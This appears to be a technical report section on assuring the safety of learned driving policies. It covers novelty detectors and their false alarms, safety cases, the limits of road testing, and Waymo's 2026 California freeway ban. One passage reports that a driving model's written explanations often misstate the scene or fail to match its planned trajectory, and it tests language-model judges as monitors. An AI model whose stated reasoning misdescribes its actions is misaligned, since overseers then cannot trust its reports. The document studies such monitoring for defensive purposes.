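In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider and colleagues distinguish three causes of novelty. The environment may have changed since training, the policy may have explored too little of it, or the network may have failed to learn or retain what the policy encountered. Developers could in principle find the last two problems before release, because both exist in the training environment, but they cannot find later changes to the environment this way.

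### Competing definitions

The same paper gives one strict definition of the unknown and seven looser ones based on similarity.

| Basis of the definition | A situation is familiar if ... | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | it occurred in training | Allows no generalisation |
| Single state | the state is close to a training state | Ignores time |
| Trajectory | each step is close to the same step of a training sequence | Ignores the shape of the manoeuvre |
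| Process | it fits the process that generated the training data | Needs a model of that process |
| Context | properties such as friction are unchanged | Somebody has to choose the properties |
| Meaning | it involves the same kinds of objects or events | No general method measures this |
| Reward | the expected future reward is similar | A deployed policy usually receives no reward |
| Task | the aim is the same | The same task can involve very different states |

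A monitor that counts a situation as familiar only if it is identical to one in training would classify every drive as unfamiliar, because no two drives are identical. This strict definition is still attractive for a safety case, because engineers have already observed the policy's behaviour in every situation that meets it.

The looser definitions can give different results for the same situation. On black ice, the car's speed and the gaps around it may match thousands of training states, so the situation is familiar under a definition based on single states but new under one based on the process or the context.

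Researchers also disagree about whether sensor errors count as out-of-distribution (OOD). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) reserves the term for severe changes to the decision process itself, such as a change in how actions affect the next state. A dirty camera lens would not count, because the road still behaves as before. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) includes both sensor errors and changes to the decision process under "generalised" OOD detection. A dirty lens can cause a crash whether or not it counts as OOD, so a safety case has to state which kinds of novelty its detector covers.

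### Disagreement, prediction error and sequences

An *ensemble* is a group of networks that developers train for the same job on different random samples of the data. Suppose *M* networks each predict the next state from the current state and action. The detector computes how far their predictions lie from the average prediction:

$$z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left\lVert \hat s^{(m)}_{t+1}-\bar s_{t+1}\right\rVert^{2}$$

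The monitor raises an alarm when the score *z_t* exceeds a threshold, typically a high percentile of the scores on ordinary drives. The networks should agree where they had plenty of training data and differ where they had little. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021), an early comparison of three uncertainty methods, found that ensembles worked best.

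But networks can agree and all be wrong. Suppose a car at 20 m/s brakes on ice for half a second, and its measured speed falls to 19.2 m/s. Five networks trained on dry roads may all predict about 18 m/s, so their disagreement is close to zero even though each prediction is off by about 1.2 m/s.

A detector based on prediction error uses that difference of 1.2 m/s. Haider and his co-authors built one in 2023 called PEDM, in which each of five networks predicts a range of possible next states instead of a single one. The program draws 200 samples *k* from each network's range and compares all 1,000 with the state that actually follows:

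$$z_t=\min_{m,k}\left\lVert s_{t+1}-\hat s^{(m,k)}_{t+1}\right\rVert^{2}$$

Because the detector takes the minimum, one accurate prediction is enough for it to classify the step as familiar. PEDM works much like Fulton and Platzer's model monitor, but it uses a learned model instead of verified equations, which removes the need to write the equations but also means there is no proof. PEDM also needs the result of an action, whereas a detector can compute disagreement before the car acts.

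The researchers tested PEDM on four simulated control tasks, with disturbances such as heavier bodies, altered actions and external forces. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random novel step a higher score than a random ordinary one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For severe disturbances, prediction error achieved an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.96, while disagreement among the same networks achieved only 0.48 to 0.74. Changes of about 1 per cent went largely undetected, but they hardly affected the policy's reward.

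A good policy can make a change hard to detect. In pole balancing, the policy corrected even strong disturbances so well that the system stayed in familiar states. A detector that measured only the distance to those states scored 0.49, while PEDM scored 0.96.

The threshold is harder to choose than the score. Haider and colleagues set it at the highest error on ordinary data, which worked reasonably well in three tasks. In the fourth, longer episodes produced more data and more extreme errors, so the threshold was too high. A car maker with millions of recorded drives would face the same problem on a larger scale.

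Some disturbances are too small to show in any single step, such as a smudge on a lens that slightly shifts many readings in the same direction. To detect these, Nasvytis and colleagues developed DEXTER, which examines the last ten states together. It computes statistics such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. It then uses *isolation forests*, which split the data at random and count the splits needed to separate each point from the rest. Unusual points need fewer splits and receive a higher score *A_t*.

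A version of DEXTER adds up the excess over the ordinary average *Ā*:

$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+A_t-\bar A\right)$$

The alarm sounds when *S_t* exceeds a threshold that about 1 per cent of ordinary episodes would reach. If the average score is normally 0.40 and a smudge raises it to 0.45, *S_t* grows by 0.05 per step and reaches a threshold of 1 after about 20 steps, even though no single score is unusual.

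In their simplest test, Nasvytis and colleagues replaced random noise with noise that was correlated over time but no stronger. DEXTER raised the alarm after 20 to 28 steps on average, while PEDM with the same adding-up rule did not react within the episode. PEDM was faster for severe, sudden changes in pole balancing, taking 1 to 3 steps where DEXTER took at least 50. A car would therefore need both types of monitor, which together would raise more false alarms than either alone.

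Computing power may be a smaller obstacle. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that uses two simple statistics and matched or beat detectors that need about 600 times as much computation.

### From "is this new?" to "will this be unsafe?"

In their 2024 experiments, Haider and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and move it to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 ordinary episodes. They then froze the policy and ran 100 episodes with each of five disturbances: the box was twice as large in each dimension, 20 times as heavy, replaced by a sphere, placed near the edge of the table, or moving at 0.25 m/s. They counted an episode as unsafe if the object fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimetres.

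The researchers replayed every unsafe episode and stopped the arm at earlier and earlier steps until the fall no longer happened. This gave the latest step at which an alarm could still have prevented the fall.

| Disturbance | Task completed | Unsafe episodes | Preventable by stopping | Average warning needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0 | – | – |
| Larger box | 14 | 52 | 51 | 12.6 steps |
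| Heavier box | 82 | 30 | 30 | 18.9 steps |
| Sphere | 56 | 36 | 32 | 16.3 steps |
| Box near edge | 89 | 12 | 11 | 9.9 steps |
| Moving box | 44 | 68 | 27 | 20.2 steps |

They compared three detectors. A nearest-neighbour method measured the distance from the current state to the training states. A sequence network (LSTM) predicted the next few states from earlier ones, and PEDM predicted the next state from the current state and action. For the safety test, they set each threshold so that 99 per cent of ordinary validation data counted as familiar. The scores below follow the order nearest neighbour / LSTM / PEDM.

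| Disturbance | AUROC for "is this new?" | Alarm in time to prevent harm | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger box | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 83% / 94% / 98% | 100% / 98% / 98% |
| Heavier box | 0.76 / 0.77 / 0.78 | 10% / 13% / 43% | 40% / 54% / 56% |
| Sphere | 0.97 / 0.98 / 0.98 | 58% / 69% / 81% | 97% / 97% / 98% |
| Box near edge | 0.83 / 0.73 / 0.77 | 92% / 67% / 75% | 86% / 70% / 52% |
| Moving box | 0.95 / 0.98 / 0.98 | 18% / 32% / 29% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
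| Average | 0.90 / 0.89 / 0.90 | 52% / 55% / 65% | 85% / 84% / 81% |

The three detectors are practically tied at recognising novelty. When the alarm has to come in time, PEDM leads by 10 percentage points and the nearest-neighbour method drops from joint first to last. The change is largest for the heavier box, whose weight becomes apparent only when the arm handles it, and PEDM is the only one of the three that models the effect of actions. The nearest-neighbour method remains best for a box near the edge, where a single state is enough to reveal the problem.

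The false alarms are the more serious result. Of the 500 disturbed episodes, 302 involved no unsafe fall, but the detectors usually raised an alarm in those too, correctly detecting a change that was harmless. Monitors for image networks have a similar problem. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, found that very good scores for novelty detection can give a false impression of safety, and recommend judging a monitor by whether it catches the network's wrong outputs.

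### Fast alarms and accurate scores

*OOD-RL-Bench* compares eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, under nine kinds of anomaly. Mittag and colleagues fitted the detectors to 30 ordinary flights. They then ran 20 disturbed flights for each anomaly, which began at step 166 of up to 500. Four of the detectors show the range of results:

| Detector | Average AUROC | Average delay (at most 334 steps) | Ordinary steps flagged when it catches 95% of anomalous ones |
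|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 272 steps | 38% |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 49 steps | 38% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 132 steps | 64% |
| Cumulative sum | 0.495 | 146 steps | 81% |

The detector with the best score was the slowest to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest error on ordinary validation flights. Noise, missing readings and shuffled readings were easy to detect, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for the best detector. The hardest anomaly changed the spacecraft's motion only when it fired its main engine. The best AUROC for this anomaly was 0.636, and the detector with that score never raised an alarm. A comparable fault in a car would be brakes that had weakened since they were last used.

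Mittag and colleagues compare each anomalous step with the same step of an undisturbed flight. One detector scored 0.901 without this control and 0.539 with it, because the anomaly score it outputs rises late in every flight. The benchmark covers only one task and one policy, so its ranking of detectors may not carry over to driving.

### A guaranteed detection rate

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, claim to guarantee that at least a fraction 1 − δ of out-of-distribution transitions will trigger an alarm. Their definition of out-of-distribution covers both states that were rare in training and changes in the dynamics. The method uses five conditional variational autoencoders, networks that each compress and reconstruct the next state, given the current one. Reconstruction errors tend to be larger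 for transitions that were rare in training.

The program first records the errors on ordinary transitions. With δ = 0.05, it sets the threshold at the 5th percentile of these errors. It raises an alarm if all five networks' errors on a new transition reach this threshold.

Such a low threshold flags most unfamiliar transitions, but it also flags most ordinary ones, because it is set so that about 95 per cent of ordinary errors lie above it. Requiring all five networks to agree reduces false alarms, but at least 75 per cent of ordinary transitions would still trigger one. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a high detection rate produces a high false-alarm rate.

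Calibration requires numerous, representative ordinary transitions, but these give no information about how large the errors on unfamiliar transitions will be. The guarantee therefore also assumes that novel transitions produce errors at least as large as ordinary ones, and that the five networks' errors exceed the threshold together. This assumption would fail if an autoencoder happened to reconstruct a novel transition well.

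In tests on four simulated tasks, the method's overall AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.88, higher than that of the four detectors it was compared with. AUROC measures how well the method separates the two kinds of transition over all thresholds, so these scores do not confirm the guarantee at any particular threshold.

### Comparing a driving model's reasoning with its trajectory

Some recent driving models produce a written explanation along with each planned trajectory, so a monitor can check whether the two agree. If the explanation describes a lane change to the left but the trajectory runs into the kerb, something is wrong, whether or not the scene is new. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tests this check on 150 pairs of explanation and trajectory from NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5.

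A third of the explanations were unreliable, mostly because they mentioned something the camera images did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the trajectory. The trajectory was unsafe in 7 of these 26 cases, compared with 2 of the 74 cases where the explanation and trajectory matched.

The monitor uses a language model to score the match from 1 to 5 and raises an alarm at 1 or 2. Raw coordinates can make an ordinary bend look like a lane change, so the best version also gives the model the car's position relative to the mapped lane. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, this version found 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 4 of the 74 matching pairs. It flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe trajectories, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. Two novelty detectors were also tested, both of which measured how badly a network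 reconstructed the camera images. One flagged 3 of the unsafe trajectories and the other flagged none.

Most judges are slow. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took a median of 3.75 seconds per check, in which time a car at 20 m/s travels 75 metres. A model that returns probabilities instead of text took about 0.1 seconds but flagged 38 safe trajectories. People had also removed the unreliable explanations before these tests, which nobody could do in a moving car. No alarm affected the driving.

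### Thirty-six false alarms an hour

Even a much better detector would have trouble with rare dangers. Suppose one second in 10,000 is dangerously novel, and a detector that checks once a second catches 95 per cent of these seconds and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the others. The probability that an alarm is genuine is

$$\frac{0.95\times 0.0001}{0.95\times 0.0001+0.01\times 0.9999}\approx 0.0094,$$

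or fewer than one in a hundred. An hour of driving produces about 36 false alarms, while a genuine one comes about every three hours. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01 per cent. If dangerous novelty is rarer than this example assumes, the proportion of genuine alarms is lower still.

This problem is hard to see in published tests because they contain far more danger than a normal road. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested monitors on driving planners whose plans entered a new collision episode every 26 to 45 seconds. At one false alarm every two minutes, the best monitor detected 34 to 54 per cent of these episodes. Detecting 71 to 84 per cent required a false alarm every 30 seconds. On a road with far fewer dangerous plans, nearly all of the monitor's alarms would be false.

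When Yu and colleagues required two consecutive alarms from one version of their monitor, the share of alarms that were correct rose from 58 to 88 per cent, but the share of mismatches detected fell from 88 to 60 per cent.

### What a needless fallback costs

The right false-alarm rate depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose every alarm in the example triggers an emergency stop, half of the dangerous seconds would lead to a crash without a stop, and stopping always prevents the crash. In 10,000 seconds of driving, the monitor prevents 0.475 crashes on average but causes about 100 needless stops. If more than one needless stop in 210 leads to a crash, for instance because the driver behind reacts too late, the monitor causes more crashes than it prevents.

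*RESCUE* (2026) examined a similar trade-off for a robot arm that stops and restarts its task at every alarm. The calculated break-even rates for false alarms were 1.01 and 0.45 per cent for two robot models. The monitor's actual rates were about 7 per cent, against a target of 5 per cent, so acting on its alarms did more harm than good.

Handing the decision to a person is not an easy solution. If a remote operator needed one minute to clear each alarm, one car with 36 false alarms an hour would take up more than half of the operator's time. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that false alarms can train operators to ignore alerts.

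False alarms do less harm when the response is milder. The car could lengthen its following distance at a weak alarm and stop only when the evidence is strong. Yu and colleagues suggest a similar division. At the strictest threshold, their lane-aware monitor caught only 27 to 42 per cent of mismatches, but 77 to 88 per cent of its alarms were correct, which could justify a disruptive fallback. At the loosest threshold, it caught nearly all mismatches but raised so many false alarms that the only suitable response was to record the plan for later review.

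A correct alarm helps only if the fallback can still handle the situation. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that most of the remaining failures in its tests happened after the monitor had triggered the fallback, which could not always recover in dense traffic.

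## How are training limits, monitors and field data joined in a safety case?

Constrained policies still crash in tests, and monitors miss dangers and raise false alarms, so neither can support a safety goal alone. Engineers can combine them in a safety case, which sets out what each contributes and which field data would contradict those claims.

### Four claims about a system that changes

Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, outlined an argument of this kind. Its top-level claim is that the learning system is "acceptably safe", so engineers first have to define what is acceptable, to whom, and in which environment. Four further claims support it:

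- The system is safe as currently configured.
- When the system changes its behaviour in response to rewards and costs, it introduces no new hazard.
- If it cannot change safely, it can still move safely into a fail-safe state.
- The fail-safe state is itself safe.

Bragg and Habli considered a system that keeps learning in use. A frozen policy changes only when the manufacturer retrains it and releases a new version, so the claim about change has to hold for every update.

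Training limits and tests of the finished policy help support the claim about the current configuration. Monitors support the claim about reaching a fail-safe state, because the car has to recognise that it can no longer continue. Bragg and Habli distinguish *lagging indicators*, such as past accidents, from *leading indicators*, which show that a system is moving towards a hazard. For a car following another, a collision is a lagging indicator and a rising number of short gaps is a leading one.

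They also warn that a very protective cost mechanism may remove the benefit of using reinforcement learning, and that strict limits on learning may prevent the system from discovering the safest behaviour. They suggest letting the system make its mistakes in simulation, but the safety case must then account for the differences between the simulator and the road. They only outline their argument and leave others to provide the evidence for all four claims.

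### Six stages and a simulated vehicle

AMLAS-RL, a method from the University of York, describes how to produce such evidence. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* demonstrates it on a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle, which has to reach a goal while avoiding one obstacle and eight unsafe zones, all placed at random. It starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step. There are three safety requirements:

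1. The vehicle reaches the goal with energy left with a probability of at least 0.6.
2. It spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
3. It collides with the obstacle with a probability of at most 0.1.

The method has six stages:

1. *Safety scoping.* Engineers analyse the hazards and assign safety requirements to the learned component. In the example, a hazard study finds that about 20 steps in unsafe zones could seriously endanger the cargo.
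2. *Safety requirements.* Engineers translate these into requirements on the policy. The example needs no translation because the policy controls the whole vehicle. A car's driving policy depends on perception and brakes, so its engineers would need contracts at this stage. They also mark the requirements that conflict with reaching the goal, since developers may want to treat those violations as costs.
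3. *Data management.* Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of training data, so engineers specify how the simulator should generate experience. They also write plans for training, internal tests and verification. An independent team writes the verification plan, which the developers cannot see.
4. *Model learning.* Developers choose the reward and the algorithm, train the policy and run the internal tests. The example policy turns 48 sensor readings into speeds for the two wheels.
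5. *Verification.* The independent team looks for conditions in which the policy fails. Besides 500 random trials, it runs 250 trials that start 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also uses 5,000 trials to build a simplified probabilistic model, which the program PRISM then checks against the requirements.
6. *Deployment.* Engineers test the policy inside the complete system and log the sequences of behaviour that lead to failures. If the log traces a failure to a particular action, they may add a shield that overrides it.

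The example produced these results:

| Requirement | Internal tests (1,000 trials) | Random verification (500 trials) | Starts near the obstacle (250 trials) | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal with energy left: at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Steps in unsafe zones: at most 20 | 15.94 on average | 15.51 on average | 23.48 on average | 17.52 on average |
| Collisions: at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

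When the vehicle started near the obstacle, it failed the requirements on reaching the goal and on unsafe zones, so the York researchers advise returning to stage 3 instead of deploying the policy. The policy would have passed if tested only from random starts, because few of them are that close to the obstacle.

AMLAS-RL covers a single component and assumes that the system's requirements are correct. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), also published by York, covers the whole system.

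### What these results establish

The researchers treat 60.2 per cent as meeting the 60 per cent requirement, but the sampling error on 1,000 trials is about three percentage points either way, so the true success rate could be as low as 57 per cent. They would have needed about 626 successes, instead of 602, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at least 60 per cent. If the true rate is 60.2 per cent, showing that it exceeds 60 per cent would take roughly 160,000 trials.

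The apparent failure near the obstacle is just as uncertain, because a result of 57.6 per cent in 250 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 51 to 64 per cent. The evidence on the collision requirement is stronger. The 27 collisions in 500 random trials put the true rate for random starts clearly below 10 per cent, although the 19 collisions in the 250 harder trials are compatible with a rate of about 11 per cent.

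The requirement allows at most 20 steps in unsafe zones in each mission, but the tests measure an average across missions. If four missions in five spent 5 steps in unsafe zones and the fifth spent 60, the average would be only 16, despite the fifth mission being far over the limit. An average of 23.48 shows that the vehicle broke the requirement, because some missions must have exceeded 20 steps, but an average of 15.94 does not show that it met the requirement. Counting the missions that exceeded 20 steps would have shown directly whether it did.

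The example also uses fixed penalties instead of constrained learning. The reward function adds reward for progress towards the goal and subtracts 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. A hundred steps in unsafe zones therefore carry the same total penalty as one collision, and neither penalty is derived from the safety requirements.

A Lagrangian method might not have fixed the weakness near the obstacle. With a limit of 20 steps on average over random starts, a policy averaging 15.94 already complies, so training would lower the penalty, which could make the difficult starts worse. Developers would have to set a separate limit for those starts, and they would know to do so only after someone had tested them separately.

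PRISM calculates exact probabilities for the model, but the model's transition probabilities come from trials in the same simulator. The verification results therefore cannot reveal differences between the simulator and a real vehicle, which the researchers plan to study later with a physical robot. Model checking can still help find patterns, such as a tendency to pass close to objects on certain routes.

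The printed formulas also swap the model's codes for a collision (2) and for reaching the goal (3). As printed, they require the vehicle to collide at least 60 per cent of the time and reach its goal at most 10 per cent of the time. The reported results make sense only with the codes the right way round, so the mistake is probably in the paper and not in the software. A model checker would have checked the wrong formula just as rigorously, so a safety case needs somebody to compare each formula with the requirement it represents.

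### Why road tests cannot close the argument

A manufacturer might hope to avoid these problems by driving the finished car until nobody can doubt its safety. Suppose collisions occur independently, with a mean distance of μ between them. The probability of driving *n* kilometres without one is *e*^(−*n*/μ). To show with 95 per cent confidence that the mean distance is at least μ, the car needs

$$e^{-n/\mu}\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge \mu\ln 20\approx 3\mu.$$

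In an example from researchers at the University of York, demonstrating a mean of 3.85 million kilometres between collisions requires about 11.6 million kilometres of driving without a collision. A hundred cars, each driving 500 kilometres a day, would need almost eight months to cover that distance. A single collision would raise the required distance to about 18 million kilometres.

California requires far less test driving. Under rules approved in April 2026, manufacturers of light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles in each phase (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Driving that distance without a collision would support a mean of only about 27,000 kilometres between collisions. According to the California State Assembly, all permit holders together drove more than 9 million test miles (about 14.5 million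 kilometres) in the year to November 2025. This is slightly more than York's figure, but the total covers many companies and software versions.

The calculation also assumes that the test roads match the roads where the car will be used, and the count restarts whenever the manufacturer retrains the policy.

### Using road data to test assumptions

Data from released cars become more useful when engineers connect them to individual claims. For the goal "do not hit the vehicle ahead", part of a safety case might look like this:

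| Claim | Evidence before release | Data from the road that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy rarely needs the shield | Training with a cost limit, then tests of the frozen policy | More shield interventions per 1,000 km than in the tests |
| At 20 m/s, a gap of 40.4 m is long enough | The proof of the following-distance rule | Vehicles ahead that brake harder than 8 m/s² |
| The car can brake at 4 m/s² | Track tests on every permitted surface | Full braking that achieves less |
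| The monitor slows the car in time when fog forms | Tests with gradual and sudden fog | Recorded drives with late alarms |
| The fallback does not endanger traffic behind | Simulated and track tests | Near-collisions from behind after an alarm |

These data accumulate much faster than collision data. If a warning sign occurs once per 1,000 kilometres, 100,000 kilometres will produce about 100 examples, enough to estimate its rate to within about 20 per cent. At a rate of one collision per 3.85 million kilometres, the same precision would require 385 million kilometres.

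Estimating crash risk from warning signs is harder. *In use monitoring of AVs*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, recommends both leading and lagging indicators. It notes that leading indicators produce much more data, but that nobody has yet established how closely they correlate with risk. Fewer shield interventions, for instance, may not mean fewer crashes, because training can remove mostly the dangers that a monitor would have handled anyway, as Terrosi and colleagues found with their emergency-braking monitor.

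### A failure estimate for each situation

A fleet's overall failure rate can hide poor performance in a few conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, therefore divide the ODD into situations, such as "foggy, at dawn or dusk", and keep a separate estimate for each. After *r* successes and *s* failures in a situation, the estimated success rate *E* and the remaining uncertainty *u* are

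$$E=\frac{r+1}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

Before there are any data, the method treats success and failure as equally likely. As data arrive, the estimate moves towards the observed rate and the uncertainty shrinks. The method also combines the estimates for each situation into an overall estimate, weighted by how often each situation occurs.

Herd and colleagues tested this on a network that detects objects in images of road traffic. Over all conditions, it detected 65 per cent of 24,650 people. The estimated detection rate was also 65 per cent on clear days, but 58 per cent on rainy nights and 25 per cent in fog at dawn or dusk. The last figure is based on only 22 people, of whom the network detected five, so its exact value is uncertain. But if the 22 outcomes were independent, a result this low would be very unlikely from a network that normally detects 65 per cent of people.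 Engineers who looked only at the overall figure would miss a good reason to exclude such fog from the ODD until they had more data.

The car's estimate of its situation may be uncertain. If a failure occurs when the estimated probability of rain is 80 per cent, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a failure to the rainy count and 0.2 to the dry count. This works if the probabilities are accurate. When Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned clear-day results to foggy mornings, the detector appeared safer in fog than it was, and the effect was largest where data were scarce.

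Applying the method to a driving policy would be harder. A detector either finds a person or misses one, but engineers would have to define failure for a policy, perhaps as a shield intervention or a short gap. *Shadow mode*, in which a component runs in the car without controlling it, would also provide less evidence. It suits a detector because the detector's outputs do not affect the next image. But when a policy in shadow mode proposes a lane change, the car does not make it, so engineers never observe how other drivers would have responded or what the policy would have done next.

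The number of situations also grows quickly with the number of properties. Ten properties with three possible values each produce 59,049 situations, most of which would have almost no data. CUBICS has no estimate for a situation that the engineers did not include in the ODD.

It also never discounts old data, as Herd and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a policy fails 10 times in its first 10,000 trials, then traffic changes and it fails 10 times in the next 1,000. The estimated failure rate would be about 0.2 per cent, although the current rate is 1 per cent. Retraining makes this problem worse, because the old counts come from a different policy.

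### Reopening a claim after a change

*Continuous assurance* means keeping the safety argument up to date for as long as the system is in use. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this by linking each claim to its evidence in a form that software can read. A claim can also have a monitor attached, or a minimum confidence level such as 0.95.

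Suppose a monitor checks the claim that a car can brake at 4 m/s², and it records repeated braking at only 3.5 m/s² on worn brakes. The software might then mark the claim as reopened and attach the recordings. Engineers would trace every claim that depends on it, including the 40.4-metre following distance, and classify each as valid, invalid or uncertain. They would decide whether to repair the argument with a new proof, more simulation or a manual review, starting with the claims that matter most for safety and considering the cost of new evidence. Meanwhile, the cars would need longer gaps or lower speeds because the old argument no longer covers them.

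Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part used before release. Their example is a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store. When the robot's specifications or PRISM results change, their software regenerates the corresponding part of the argument. The monitoring and update handling have been designed but not built, so the process has not yet been shown to keep up with a fleet that reports thousands of events a day.

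The proof of a shield and the measurements of the brakes still hold after a policy is retrained. But engineers have to test the policy again, both on its own and with its monitor. The tests of the policy on its own include checking that it meets its cost limits. A novelty detector also needs a new threshold if the updated policy takes the car into different situations.

Testing only the problem that prompted the update can miss new failures. For the driving model fine-tuned on nuPlan scenarios it had handled unsafely, such a test would have shown which of those scenarios were fixed but missed the much larger number of safe scenarios that became unsafe.

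### What standards and regulators require

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, supplements the standards on malfunctions and functional insufficiencies for systems that use artificial intelligence. It calls for a safety argument about the AI system and measures that keep this argument valid during operation. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case for the product's whole life, with safety performance indicators that use road data to measure whether individual claims still hold. Neither standard sets a maximum collision rate for every car, so manufacturers have to justify what they consider acceptable.

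The UN rules adopted in June 2026 make much of this approach law in countries that apply them. According to the UK government's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles*, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act combines technical approval of the vehicle, authorisation for it to drive itself, and continuing regulation while it is in use.

The California DMV issues separate permits for testing and deploying automated vehicles and can restrict them later. In April, its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced stricter safety requirements and stronger enforcement. Within seven months, the DMV had removed motorways from the ODD of the largest robotaxi operator in the United States.

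### Waymo's withdrawal from freeways

Waymo's permitted domain had been growing until then. The DMV approved a larger ODD, covering more of northern and southern California, on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* to the California Public Utilities Commission. The commission approved the matching passenger safety plan on 14 August 2026 (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

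Waymo had already had problems on freeways by then, and it paused its freeway rides in May 2026. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reported that the company filed a recall in June after 13 incidents at construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area during April and May. The cars were to stay off freeways until they received a software update, and Waymo resumed freeway rides later that year.

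On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. In its notice, the DMV cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", which it said had continued despite earlier corrections (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The restriction applies to both deployment and driverless testing (MyNewsLA, 2026, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

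In giving its reason, the DMV described what the cars did but did not say whether perception, the map or the planner was at fault. In a safety case, the failed claim would be that the car recognises a closed road and stays out of it. Waymo said the Route 101 incident caused no collision or injury, so the DMV acted on a leading indicator of harm.

Waymo's good overall record did not settle that claim. In May the Miami Herald reported Waymo's own figures of 170 million autonomous miles and 13 times fewer injury-causing collisions than human drivers. That distance is more than 20 times York's example, although it covers many software versions. The injury figure combines all of Waymo's routes, so the system could still have a serious weakness at freeway closures.

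Waymo's figures for construction zones have the same limitation. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports Waymo's statement that its cars passed through such zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, 13 incidents in two months would be about one per 47,000 passages. But most of those passages were probably on ordinary streets, since Waymo offered freeway rides in only five areas. The rate at closed freeway lanes could be far higher, and a method that separates situations, such as CUBICS, would show the difference.

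Confirming a repair from road data alone would also take a long time. Suppose the update was meant to reduce incursions to a tenth of their earlier rate, from 13 in two months to 1.3. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the fleet would need to drive for about four and a half months without an incursion, covering the same freeway distance each month as before. One incursion would extend the period to more than seven months.

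Before it lifts the restriction, the DMV wants proof that Waymo's driverless system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, Potter reports. Waymo can collect some of this evidence without passengers, because it still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. The DMV has not set a date for a decision.
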